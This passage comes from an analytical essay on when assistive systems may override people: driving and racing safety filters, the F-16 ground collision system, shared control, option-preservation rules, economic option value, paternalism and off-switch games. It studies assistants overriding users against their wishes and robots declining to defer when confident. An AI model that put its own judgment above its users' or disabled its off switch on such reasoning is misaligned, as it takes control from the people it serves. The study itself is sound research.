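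The last-resort filter comes close to applying the trigger rule to a single option, that of stopping before the tree. The minimal-correction filter breaks the rule because it brakes at 30 m, when the driver hasn't yet closed off any option and has another quarter of a second to brake herself. A designer who took the trigger rule literally would have to choose the last-resort filter, even if drivers liked it less.

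### The racing study

Oh and colleagues had people drive with both filters in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. Exact methods for computing V can handle about six variables. The racing filter needed 133, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate Q instead, and the training took more than three weeks.

The researchers recruited 83 unpaid participants from their university. In the ten-minute main session, 29 drove with the minimal-correction filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Everyone also drove unassisted for five minutes before and after this session. The researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect all three groups. Arrows on the screen showed drivers how a filter was changing their input.

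The minimal-correction filter intervened during 30.3% of the drive, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its corrections were smaller on average (0.184 compared with 0.305). The size of a correction combines the changes to steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The table compares the minimal-correction group with the other two.

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with last-resort filter |
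|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |
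| Lap time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

So the drivers whose filter intervened more often felt more in control, presumably because they minded large corrections more than frequent ones. But the paper does not make clear whether the average corrections include the moments when the filter did nothing. If they don't, the two filters changed the drivers' inputs by almost the same total amount, and the gentler filter only spread the changes out.

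Oh and colleagues also conclude that their filter doesn't reduce the driver's sense of control compared with having no filter, but the evidence for this is weaker. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness, and a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 25 to 29 people. The minimal-correction group rated the assistant as more trustworthy and competent than the unassisted group did, but the unassisted group answered those questions without having had an assistant.

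The paper gives two possible reasons for the lack of a clear effect on collisions. First, the researchers trained the filter to treat the opponent as part of the environment, not as an adversary. An opponent who wants to cause a crash can always swerve into the car alongside, so a filter that guarded against this would never allow overtaking. Second, participants who overtook too fast tended to leave the track afterwards, which ended the encounter before they could hit anyone.

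In the final session, when no one had help, the unassisted group's lap times kept improving, while both filter groups were slower than they had been with help. This might be a sign of over-reliance, but the differences weren't significant.

### A filter in service

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is essentially a last-resort filter. Its failure set is hitting the ground, and its fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up at about 5 g. As the first section explained, preventing collisions ranks below doing no harm and not interfering. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project's effort to build open-source versions, gives practical reasons for this order. If the system can't verify its sensors' readings of the aircraft's orientation, it inhibits itself, because it might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground. And if it kept interrupting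 normal flying, pilots would turn it off and lose its protection.

The engineers therefore had to find out how late a pull-up must be for pilots not to resent it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how they did this. Pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the moment an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last moment a pull-up could still clear the ground. If the driver in the tree example would always brake by 35 m, her budget is the half second it takes to get from there to 25 m.

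A system that acts only within this budget overrides people only after they would normally have acted themselves. By then, a pilot who hasn't pulled up has probably blacked out or lost track of the ground. The safe set is calculated without considering what the pilot wants, but the timing of the override provides some evidence about it.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked the familiar pull-up and the two arrows on their display, which move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

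Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014 and reports that more than 600 F-16s carry it. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. None of these figures measures how many needless pull-ups pilots experience in service, which is the concern of the second requirement.

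Light aircraft are harder to protect than fighters because they climb less well. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report on a prototype for them. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so a light aircraft using a fighter's single escape manoeuvre would have to start it earlier and would interrupt the pilot more. One solution is for the filter to consider several escape routes, such as a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right, and wait until the last of them is about to close. The prototype caused few needless activations in 53 flights, although testers also found critical deficiencies in its software.

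LeClair and colleagues treat an early pull-up as a nuisance if the pilot can safely ignore it, and as a harm if it becomes dangerous unless the pilot reacts. For harmful pull-ups, they require a way to disconnect the system at once.

### When the assistance is the danger

The filters described so far check the person's input. In *shared control*, where a person and a machine steer together, the machine's input may need checking too.

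Two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. If an operator steers a robot arm to the left of a post and the assistant steers it to the right, averaging the commands sends the arm into the post. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki et al., 2026) therefore applies the safety filter after blending the commands. In a simulated task of reaching through a shelf, the arm averaged 16.8 collisions per run with the filter, 19.3 with a penalty for closeness to obstacles instead, and 44.1 when it ignored obstacles. Collisions were also shorter and shallower with the filter than with the penalty. Some still occurred because the software enforces the barrier only approximately, one step at a time. The filter also made the arm's movements jerkier.

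Ten people then tried six versions of the system in virtual reality. Their favourites were the two extremes, no assistance and shared control with the filter. No two versions differed significantly on a combined score for workload, control, assistance and safety, which isn't surprising with ten participants.

*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies assistance that makes the whole system unstable. Its real-world example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where faulty sensor data caused an automatic system to intervene repeatedly, with catastrophic results. An earlier method by Uzun and Yildiz was meant to limit assistance by keeping the pilot's workload within bounds, but it calculated those bounds from the aircraft's actual path, which the assistance was affecting. When faulty assistance pushed the aircraft off course, the bounds moved with it and let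 the fault continue. The stepwise baseline had a similar flaw, because each override became part of the default for the next step.

Their solution is to simulate the pilot flying without assistance from the moment the assistance switches on, and to calculate the bounds from this simulated flight. Another barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one. The filter then passes on as much of the assistance as these limits allow. Uzun and Yildiz tested it in a simulation where an F-16 pilot tries to match the aircraft's nose angle to a changing target. The table shows the change in tracking error compared with the pilot alone.

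| Assistance | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Steadily growing error | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck on one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter kept all four faults under control, but it also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked. Switching the assistance off always satisfies the limits, so the filter can never be forced to keep it on. This fallback relies on the pilot being able to fly safely alone. The ground collision system is for cases where the pilot can't, so its fallback is the automatic pull-up. An aircraft with both systems would need a way to tell whether the pilot or the assistance had failed.

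### One option among many

A safe set protects only the option of avoiding the named failure, not the other options an override might take away. Suppose failure at the bridge means falling into the river. The filter lets the walker cross because she reaches the far side safely. It would also let an assistant carry her across against her will, or lock her in at Home, where she is in no danger of drowning. A last-resort filter therefore follows the two override rules only for the named option.

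The same thing can happen on the road if the driver can avoid the tree either by braking or by turning off at the last exit for 50 km. The fallback chooses whichever leaves more distance from the tree, even if that means missing the exit. A minimal-correction filter does better if she is already turning, because it stays close to her input. But it measures closeness by how far it moves the steering and pedals. A slight change in steering could make her miss the exit, while hard braking might delay her by only a few seconds.

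A designer can count more outcomes as failures. If being unable to return Home is a failure, staying in the safe set becomes a return constraint like those in the section on reversibility, and the filter stops the walker from crossing. Each added failure shrinks the safe set, so the filter overrides her in more situations. Almost every act closes some option, so if the designer counted every lost option as a failure, there would be no safe set left.

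Deployed filters leave gaps for the same reason. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL, and the ground collision system does not prevent them. AFRL has tested a combined system that covers both kinds of collision, but reported that it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

### Who defines failure

Oh and colleagues describe the conditions under which a filter must keep a system safe, including its failure set, as a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers. In their study, they chose the failure set themselves and counted leaving the track as a failure even if the driver could have rejoined without damage. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a real driver might well prefer running wide to hitting another car.

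It is unusually easy to agree that hitting the ground is a failure. Failure would be harder to define for an assistant that manages someone's money or medicine, because people disagree about whether spending all their savings or refusing a treatment counts. Whoever defines the margin decides what the person may not do, and the filter enforces that limit regardless of what she wants. The F-16's pilots have some say, because they helped determine how late the system should act and can override it or switch it off. However, limits that a person can push through in an emergency raise problems of their own.

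### When the model is wrong or no safe action remains

If the road to the tree is wet and the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², the driver needs 50 m to stop. A last-resort filter that assumes a dry road takes over only at 25 m, and the car hits the tree at about 14 m/s. The minimal-correction filter in the table starts at 32 m, which is also too late. If the last-resort filter instead assumes a wet road when the road is dry, it takes over at 50 m, twice the distance the driver needs. A filter that leaves less slack to avoid interfering therefore needs a more accurate model.

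Oh and colleagues ran into this problem with their learned estimate of Q. When they searched all possible inputs for the smallest acceptable correction, the system wasn't safe enough, because errors in the estimate made some unsafe inputs look acceptable. They searched instead among 2,000 blends of the driver's input and the fallback's, which brought failures close to zero in the study. But the smallest acceptable blend may change the driver's input more than safety requires. They note that any formal guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, which they didn't set out to prove.

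The ground collision system depends on satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, and it is designed to do nothing when its data are uncertain. This is sensible when the pilot can usually fly, but it leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected if the sensors fail at the same time.

Sometimes no safe action exists. If a deer steps into the road 15 m ahead of a car doing 20 m/s, V becomes −10 m. With γ = 0.7, the minimal-correction filter needs an input with a Q of at least −7, but the best available is −10, so no input meets its requirement. The proof that an acceptable input always exists covers only cars that start inside the safe set. The last-resort filter can still fall back on full braking, which slows the car to about 12.6 m/s before it hits the deer.

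Braking is clearly right if the road is too narrow for anything else. If the driver could swerve into a ditch instead, the filter would need a way to judge which crash is worse, and a margin in metres doesn't provide one. Assuming that a deer might step out at any moment and at any distance isn't a practical way to avoid such cases, because the only safe speed would then be zero.

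## The argument for the criterion, premise by premise

A safety filter needs somebody to decide in advance what counts as failure. An assistant that helps with a whole life has no such list, and the appeal of option preservation is that it might not need one. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant doesn't know the person's goals well.
2. Losing options is bad for her under most of the goals she might have.
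3. If an override turns out to be a mistake but has kept her options open, someone can still correct it.
4. It is easier to tell whether an act closes options than whether it makes her better off.
5. So the assistant may override her only in ways that keep her options open, and only when her own act would close them.

The conclusion combines the limit rule with the trigger rule, but the premises support the limit rule much better.

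### How little the assistant knows

Premise 1 is true of a new assistant but becomes less true the longer the assistant watches. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders obeys almost all of them at first. As it learns, it obeys fewer, until it follows only those that are best for her. An erratic person is harder to learn from, but the robot eventually improves on her orders by a larger margin. A rule that rests on the assistant's ignorance should presumably lapse once the assistant knows enough.

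But an assistant can't easily tell when that is. Milli and colleagues' robots describe each action by a list of features and estimate how much the person cares about each one. Robots whose lists included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually did as well as possible, while robots whose lists left out a feature the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been. So an assistant that has missed something important also tends to be too confident in its own judgment.

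Milli and colleagues suggest a check on the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first it ever received. With a good model, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were. The same idea would help at the bridge, because a walker whose behaviour makes no sense for any goal on the assistant's list probably has a goal that isn't on it.

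Premise 1 is therefore safer in a weaker form, that the assistant often can't tell how much it is missing. The weaker premise still gives some reason to prefer a rule that doesn't depend on the assistant's model of her goals.

### Whether losing options is bad under most goals

The standard formal treatment of premise 2 comes from economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how someone ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will later pick one. He assumed that a menu is always at least as good to her as any smaller menu contained in it. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu is worth nothing to her, then adding them to a larger menu is worth nothing either. Anyone who ranks menus this way behaves as if she were unsure of her own future tastes and valued each menu by

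V(menu) = Σ over tastes *s* of the highest U(x, s) for any item *x* on the menu

U(x, s) is the worth of item *x* if the walker's taste turns out to be *s*, already weighted for how likely that taste is. Suppose she has two possible tastes. Under the first, Home is worth 5 and Clinic 0. Under the second, Home is worth 1 and Clinic 5. A menu with only Home is worth 5 + 1 = 6, and one with only Clinic is worth 0 + 5 = 5. A menu with both is worth 5 + 5 = 10, more than either, because she can choose after learning her taste.

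If she is certain that she wants Clinic, the menu with both is worth the same to her as Clinic alone. So Kreps's assumptions imply that losing an option never helps her, but not that it always hurts. People sometimes break these assumptions on purpose. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves to a smaller menu.

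In Kreps's formula the person is uncertain about herself, whereas in premise 1 the assistant is uncertain about her. The formula still works if *s* stands for the goals the assistant thinks she might have. If every place is equally likely to be her goal, and only her goal is worth anything to her, then a menu's value is proportional to the number of places on it. Counting options is therefore the special case of Kreps's formula in which the assistant knows nothing about her.

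But the assistant has evidence about the walker's goal, because it can see what she is doing. Suppose each of the five places in the bridge world is equally likely to be her goal, and a walker makes the wrong move for her goal one time in twenty. Crossing is bad under three of the five goals, so it looks bad under "most goals". Once the assistant sees her step onto the bridge, however, the chance that she wants Far Bank or Clinic rises from 40% to about 93% (1.9 divided by 2.05). The relevant test is whether losing these options is bad for the sort of person who chooses to lose them, and often it isn't, even when premise 2 is true.

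A defender of the criterion can answer that her step is evidence about her goals only if she knows what it will do. People who don't know that the bridge collapses will walk onto it as readily for a stroll as to move house. That seems right, but then a warning would be enough. Premise 2 justifies overriding her only if she has misunderstood her situation and nobody can tell her in time, which is close to the exception Mill allowed.

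### The value of waiting

Premise 3 has the best support of the four, from work on whether to destroy irreplaceable things. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity, even if no one is averse to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road that would destroy public forest around Paris. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a developer can clear now or later.

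The bridge works just as well. Suppose the walker lives at Home and is thinking of moving to Far Bank for good. Living there is worth 60 this year and 60 next year. Living at Home is worth 50 this year. Next year it will be worth 100 if a workshop opens in Town and 0 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and she will find out which one happens before next year begins.

| Plan | This year | Next year | Expected total |
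|---|---|---|---|
| Move now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Stay for good | 50 | 100 or 0 | 100 |
| Wait, then decide | 50 | 100 or 60 | 130 |

If she replaces the uncertain 100 or 0 with its average of 50, she compares 120 with 100 and moves now. Henry proved that this shortcut leads people to make irreversible choices too often. Waiting is better because she can stay if the workshop opens and move if it doesn't. The news is worth 20 to her, since half the time it raises next year's value from 60 to 100, and waiting for it costs 10. (The terminology is a mess. *Quasi-option value* is the net gain of 10 in the OECD's definition, but *What's the Option?*, a paper comparing the rival concepts, uses it for the value of learning if one preserves, which here is 20.)

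The whole gain from waiting comes from what she learns. If she won't learn anything before next year, waiting is worth only 50 + 60 = 110 and she should move now. In the words of the OECD chapter, if ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay". An assistant that holds someone back without asking or telling her anything is usually in this position. It has kept her options open, but neither of them has learned anything, and the delay has left her worse off. Premise 3 therefore gives much stronger support to overrides that come with a question than to silent ones.

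Waiting can also mean giving up too much. If the first year at Far Bank were worth more than 70, she should move without waiting for the news. Delay can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where waiting avoids irrecoverable spending on controls that may prove unnecessary but allows more warming in the meantime. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails for people who are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

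There isn't much evidence on how large the value of waiting is in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than correctly estimating the forests' ordinary values, such as their benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. I don't expect any single figure from forests and lakes to apply to assistants.

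These cases also differ from an override in whose choice is delayed. Economists ask when a decision-maker should put off her own irreversible choice. An assistant that is about to do something irreversible to someone is in that position, so the argument directly supports the limit rule. An assistant that stops the walker from moving delays her choice instead of its own, and she may already have the information. If she knows that the workshop isn't going to open, the news is worth nothing to her and she simply loses 10 by waiting.

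### Can anyone count options?

Premise 4 sounds modest. Welfare is hard to measure, but surely an assistant can count the places someone can get to. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu worked out what one has to believe in order to measure freedom of choice by counting. They started with three assumptions:

- Any two menus with only one item offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
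- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that these assumptions force us to rank menus purely by the number of items. The two-item case is easy to follow. By the first assumption, Home alone ties with Clinic alone. Adding Town to both shows that Home and Town tie with Clinic and Town. Town alone also ties with Far Bank alone, so adding Clinic to both shows that Clinic and Town tie with Clinic and Far Bank. Therefore Home and Town tie with Clinic and Far Bank, whatever the places are like.

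Pattanaik and Xu didn't think this supported counting, because they doubted the third assumption, which ignores how similar the items are. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car. Adding a red car gives the first person a new way to travel and gives the second almost nothing, yet the assumption treats the two additions alike. Amartya Sen objected to the first assumption as well. On Sen's view, someone forced to do what she would gladly have chosen is less unfree than someone forced to do something awful, and three dreadful options offer less freedom than three excellent ones. If Sen is right, measuring someone's options requires knowing something about what she values, and premise 4 loses most of its point.

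We can sometimes tell that someone has lost options without weighing them. If everything the walker can do after an act was also open to her before it, and something else was too, then she has lost options. Locking her in at Home and carrying her across the bridge both cause this kind of loss. The limit rule "close nothing" requires only this comparison. Weights are needed when an act closes some options and opens others, as when someone takes a job in another city, and most important decisions are like that.

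Even the simple comparison requires good judgement about what people can undo. When Sufi re-rated 148 software tools for reversibility, as described earlier, only about half of the new ratings matched the old ones. Reversibility is presumably easier to judge for software than for a career or a friendship. I think premise 4 holds for obvious losses but fails for close calls, where an assistant would most need help.

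### Which rule the premises support

The case for the limit rule is fairly strong. An assistant that doesn't know a person's goals is likely to make mistakes, and those mistakes do less damage if the person can recover from them. The assistant can avoid flagrant losses of options without measuring options exactly. None of this implies that the person is wrong about anything.

The trigger rule depends almost entirely on premise 2, and premise 1 counts against the rule. If the assistant doesn't know what she wants, it doesn't know whether she is about to lose anything she cares about, and she is much more likely to know. Premise 3 helps a little, since someone the assistant wrongly holds back can cross the bridge later, but only if the limit rule also applies. If the assistant responds to her mistake by demolishing the bridge, nobody can correct that.

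The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of something like the trigger rule in *Paternalism* (1972), an essay on when one may restrict people's liberty for their own good. Mill had argued that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery. Dworkin drew from this argument what he called a narrow principle, that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned.

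Dworkin's principle compares how free a person is with the interference and without it, so it isn't quite the same as either of the two rules. At the bridge, holding the walker back leaves her five places to go instead of two, a clear gain. But demolishing the bridge leaves her three instead of two, so if we simply count places, the principle allows that too, although the limit rule forbids it.

Dworkin had other conditions that would rule it out. His case for paternalism rested only partly on range of freedom. He also asked which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as insurance against their own foolishness, and he thought dangerous decisions that are hard to reverse were good candidates. He put the burden of proof on whoever interferes. If they can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must, even if doing so is expensive or inconvenient. An assistant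 that followed this requirement would warn the walker before grabbing her arm, and would hardly ever need the trigger rule.

### Maximising expected value instead

One could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. On this rival view, an assistant that is unsure of someone's goals should do whatever has the highest expected value for her across the goals she might have. This calculation favours keeping options open when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, as in the example of moving house, whereas a separate rule about options would wrongly favour it even when they don't.

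The same approach can explain why an assistant should defer to people at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action, which could be an override. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for that person, but it is uncertain what that is.

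Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. She knows which it is, but sometimes gives the wrong answer. (For simplicity, her errors here are equally likely either way. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, errors are rarer when more is at stake.)

| Robot's move | She never errs | She errs 20% of the time | She errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
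| Act at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Asking is best until the person's error rate reaches 30%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once has an expected value of 9, and asking is better only if she errs less than 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than acting when the person makes no errors, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only if the person never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot dealing with a fallible person keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. Designers can't simply add more uncertainty to be safe, because a robot that is less sure than it should be is less useful, especially when it has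 many actions to choose from.

Options don't appear in this model. The robot defers because the person's answer is informative, and stops when it isn't. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

It may also be best not to ask a person who makes no errors at all, if the assistant knows something that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has found is old or modern, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

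| Her system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the two can do when she can't tell the assistant her version. If she could, it could decide alone. The obvious remedies don't reliably help. In some games, giving the person more information makes it best for the assistant to defer to her less.

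In this example, the assistant acts alone when the worst result is a harmless failure and asks when the worst result is a crash. An assistant following an option rule might well do the same, but here the payoffs determine the best policy. With different payoffs, the best policy could be to take an irreversible action without asking.

The bridge shows the difference more clearly. Suppose again that all five goals are equally likely before the walker moves, and that each step of delay multiplies a goal's worth by 0.9, as in the earlier table of auxiliary goals. If the assistant holds her back for one step, she saves between 0.9 and 1 if she has made a mistake and loses about 0.1 if she means to cross. Holding her back therefore has the higher expected value only if walkers make the wrong move more than about 6% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, the assistant should hold her back once. If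 she then steps onto the bridge again, and a second mistake is no likelier than the first, it should let her go, because two attempts are much better evidence than one that she means to cross. The trigger rule would permit the assistant to hold her back both times even if walkers never made mistakes.

I think expected value gives the better answer here, provided the assistant's numbers are roughly right. The best defence of the option rule is that they may be wrong. Someone has to supply the list of goals, the value of each and the rate of mistakes, and Milli and colleagues' robots did worst when their models left out something that mattered. A limit rule caps the damage from such errors, so it is a sensible constraint on an assistant that otherwise maximises expected value, at least until there is good reason to trust the assistant's model.

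### Two systems that override by expected benefit

Both of the override systems introduced in the first section work by estimating benefit, and they show what this requires. Narayanan and colleagues' chess assistant calculates, for each possible move *a* in position *s*,

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Δ is the improvement in the player's expected result if the assistant replaces her move with *a* and she then plays on with her usual mistakes. The assistant steps in when the largest Δ exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer overrides.

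Narayanan and colleagues trained a model to predict the players' moves and results, using 256 million positions from online games. In simulations with a single override, their assistant beat one that played the top choice of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. The gap in win rate was over 2 percentage points for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3 for strong ones (rated 2400). Stockfish did better when overrides were frequent, because it was then playing much of the game itself.

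They also ran a study with 20 people and 600 games. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the assistant's move than after Stockfish's or a typical human move. Among the strongest players, there was no difference between the assistant and Stockfish. The researchers chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, so we can't infer much from the results about the benefit in ordinary games. The study also didn't test *when* to override, because every game began just after the replacement move.

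This approach relies on a single agreed goal, winning, and a lot of data about how people pursue it. The option rule needs neither, but it would be useless in chess. Pawns can't move backwards and captured pieces don't return, so nearly every useful move removes some options. A strict limit rule would therefore forbid most overrides, while the trigger rule would permit one on almost every turn.

McMahan and colleagues' copilot takes over only if its action is better than the pilot's for every goal on a list, so it doesn't assume a single goal. This test is stricter than comparing expected values, because an action that is better for every goal has a higher expected value whatever the probabilities of the goals.

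Eight people tried it in a simulated moon landing, where they had to land at a marked spot. The experiment compared it with flying alone and with an earlier kind of copilot that adjusts every command.

| | Alone | Copilot adjusts every command | Copilot overrides only if better for every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the right spot | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
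| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The copilot that adjusted every command crashed less, but it often stopped people from landing. Participants felt more in control with the selective copilot and rated their influence on the craft about as highly as when they flew alone.

This copilot does need a list of goals and a way to value each action for each goal. McMahan and colleagues got the values by training an expert in a simulator, so unlike the chess assistant's values, they don't account for the person's later mistakes. The copilot can help even when the list is inaccurate. In a test where an erratic operator used a simulated arm to touch targets, the operator hit 1.6 per minute alone, 3.3 with the copilot when it was given the range of possible targets, and 2.9 when it used randomly chosen nearby positions instead.

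But a single odd goal can stop the copilot from intervening. If the list of goals includes crashing the craft on purpose, steering away from the ground is no longer better for every goal, so the copilot lets the pilot crash. McMahan and colleagues avoid this by listing only landing sites, which assumes that nobody wants to crash. The trigger rule would let the copilot step in without that assumption, because a wrecked craft can't land anywhere. But the rule would also let the copilot override a pilot who had good reason to ditch.

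## The objection from urgent goals

A pilot with good reason to ditch usually has to do it soon. The economists' case for waiting assumes that the choice will still be there afterwards, and sometimes it won't be. An *urgent goal* is one that a person can no longer achieve, or that loses much of its worth, if she delays. Such goals cause trouble for both override rules:

- The trigger rule lets the assistant stop someone who has to close some of her options now to achieve an urgent goal.
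- The limit rule forbids the assistant to close options on behalf of someone who needs it done now and can't do it herself.

A defender can point out that the trigger rule never requires the assistant to stop anyone, so a sensible assistant would let her go. But this leaves the hardest part of the decision to the assistant's good sense, and the criterion was supposed to help with that part.

### The bridge with a deadline

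Suppose Clinic stops treating people at noon, and the walker at Junction will get there in time only if she crosses now. The relevant option is treatment at Clinic, not just being there. Crossing would lose her Home, Town and Junction, which are three of her five options (0.6), while waiting would lose her only the treatment (0.2). An assistant that compares these losses would hold her at Junction until the clinic has shut.

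A strict limit rule, "close nothing", gives a better answer here because it also forbids holding her past noon, which would close the option of treatment. An assistant bound by both rules may hold her while there is time to spare, perhaps to ask whether she knows about the bridge, but must release her before that time runs out. The rules therefore set a last moment for releasing her, much as a last-resort filter sets a last moment for stepping in. But the assistant has to know about the deadline. If it counts places and ignores the time, it records no loss from holding her, because the building will still be there at one o'clock.

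The strict rule doesn't help a walker who is lying unconscious at Junction. Because she will miss the treatment if she lies still, the trigger rule no longer prevents the assistant from intervening, but the limit rule still forbids carrying her across. The assistant therefore waits beside her until noon, when it is too late for carrying her to help.

The choice of baseline can make this worse. The penalty of 0.2 for waiting comes from comparing her options after noon with those she had before. If the baseline is instead what happens when the assistant does nothing, the penalty for waiting is zero by definition, while the penalty for carrying her across is still 0.6. A measure that counts gains as well as losses raises the penalty for carrying her to 0.8, because it also penalizes the assistant for getting her treated.

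The result changes if she will die without treatment. Waiting then closes all five options, a loss of 1, and crossing closes only three. The count favours crossing without any special provision for emergencies. If death is a risk and not a certainty, with probability *p*, the expected loss from waiting is

0.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 0.2 + 0.8p

This exceeds 0.6 only when *p* is above one half. (The calculation assumes that treatment always works.)

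| If she goes untreated | Loss from waiting | Loss from crossing | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is certain to live | 0.2 | 0.6 | Waiting |
| She has a 40% chance of dying | 0.52 | 0.6 | Waiting |
| She has a 60% chance of dying | 0.68 | 0.6 | Crossing |
| She is certain to die | 1.0 | 0.6 | Crossing |

The second row is hard to accept. Hardly anyone would run a 40% risk of death to keep the road home open.

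### Three kinds of urgency

Among urgent goals, the criterion handles survival best, because someone who dies loses every option she had. An untreated injury that would leave her unable to walk also removes options, though fewer. The count may underrate these dangers, as the table shows, but they do affect it.

Option preservation gives almost no weight to a goal that expires without affecting what a person can do later. Suppose a woman is healthy, but her father is dying at a clinic and won't live past noon. If she waits, she can still go everywhere she could have gone before, including the clinic, and tomorrow she will have about as many options as she has today, but she will have missed her last chance to see him. A count of the places she can reach would show no loss, and a count that lists the visit separately would show the loss of one option among many. Weddings, apologies and elections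 are urgent in the same way, and people often accept large permanent losses for them.

The third kind of urgency comes from someone else's need. Suppose the walker is carrying medicine to her brother at Far Bank, who will die without it. Her own options are the same whether he lives or dies, and crossing closes three of them, so the trigger rule lets the assistant stop her. If the limit rule also protects bystanders, as it probably should, the strict version forbids the assistant from stopping her, because that would close all of her brother's options.

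However, a version that adds up everyone's losses goes badly wrong. The brother can reach only Far Bank and Clinic, so his death closes two options. Her crossing closes three, so the total loss is smaller if he dies. On a simple count, the fewer options someone has, the less his death matters. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to people with little power, which guards against trades like this one, but it doesn't help in the case of the father's bedside, where nobody's power is at stake.

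### Putting dates on options

One reply is that the count of options should have included time. If the clinic stops treating people at noon, the time of day belongs in the state, just as the condition of the bridge does. Options then have deadlines, such as "treatment before noon", and an assistant that holds the walker until it is too late to arrive by noon has closed that option.

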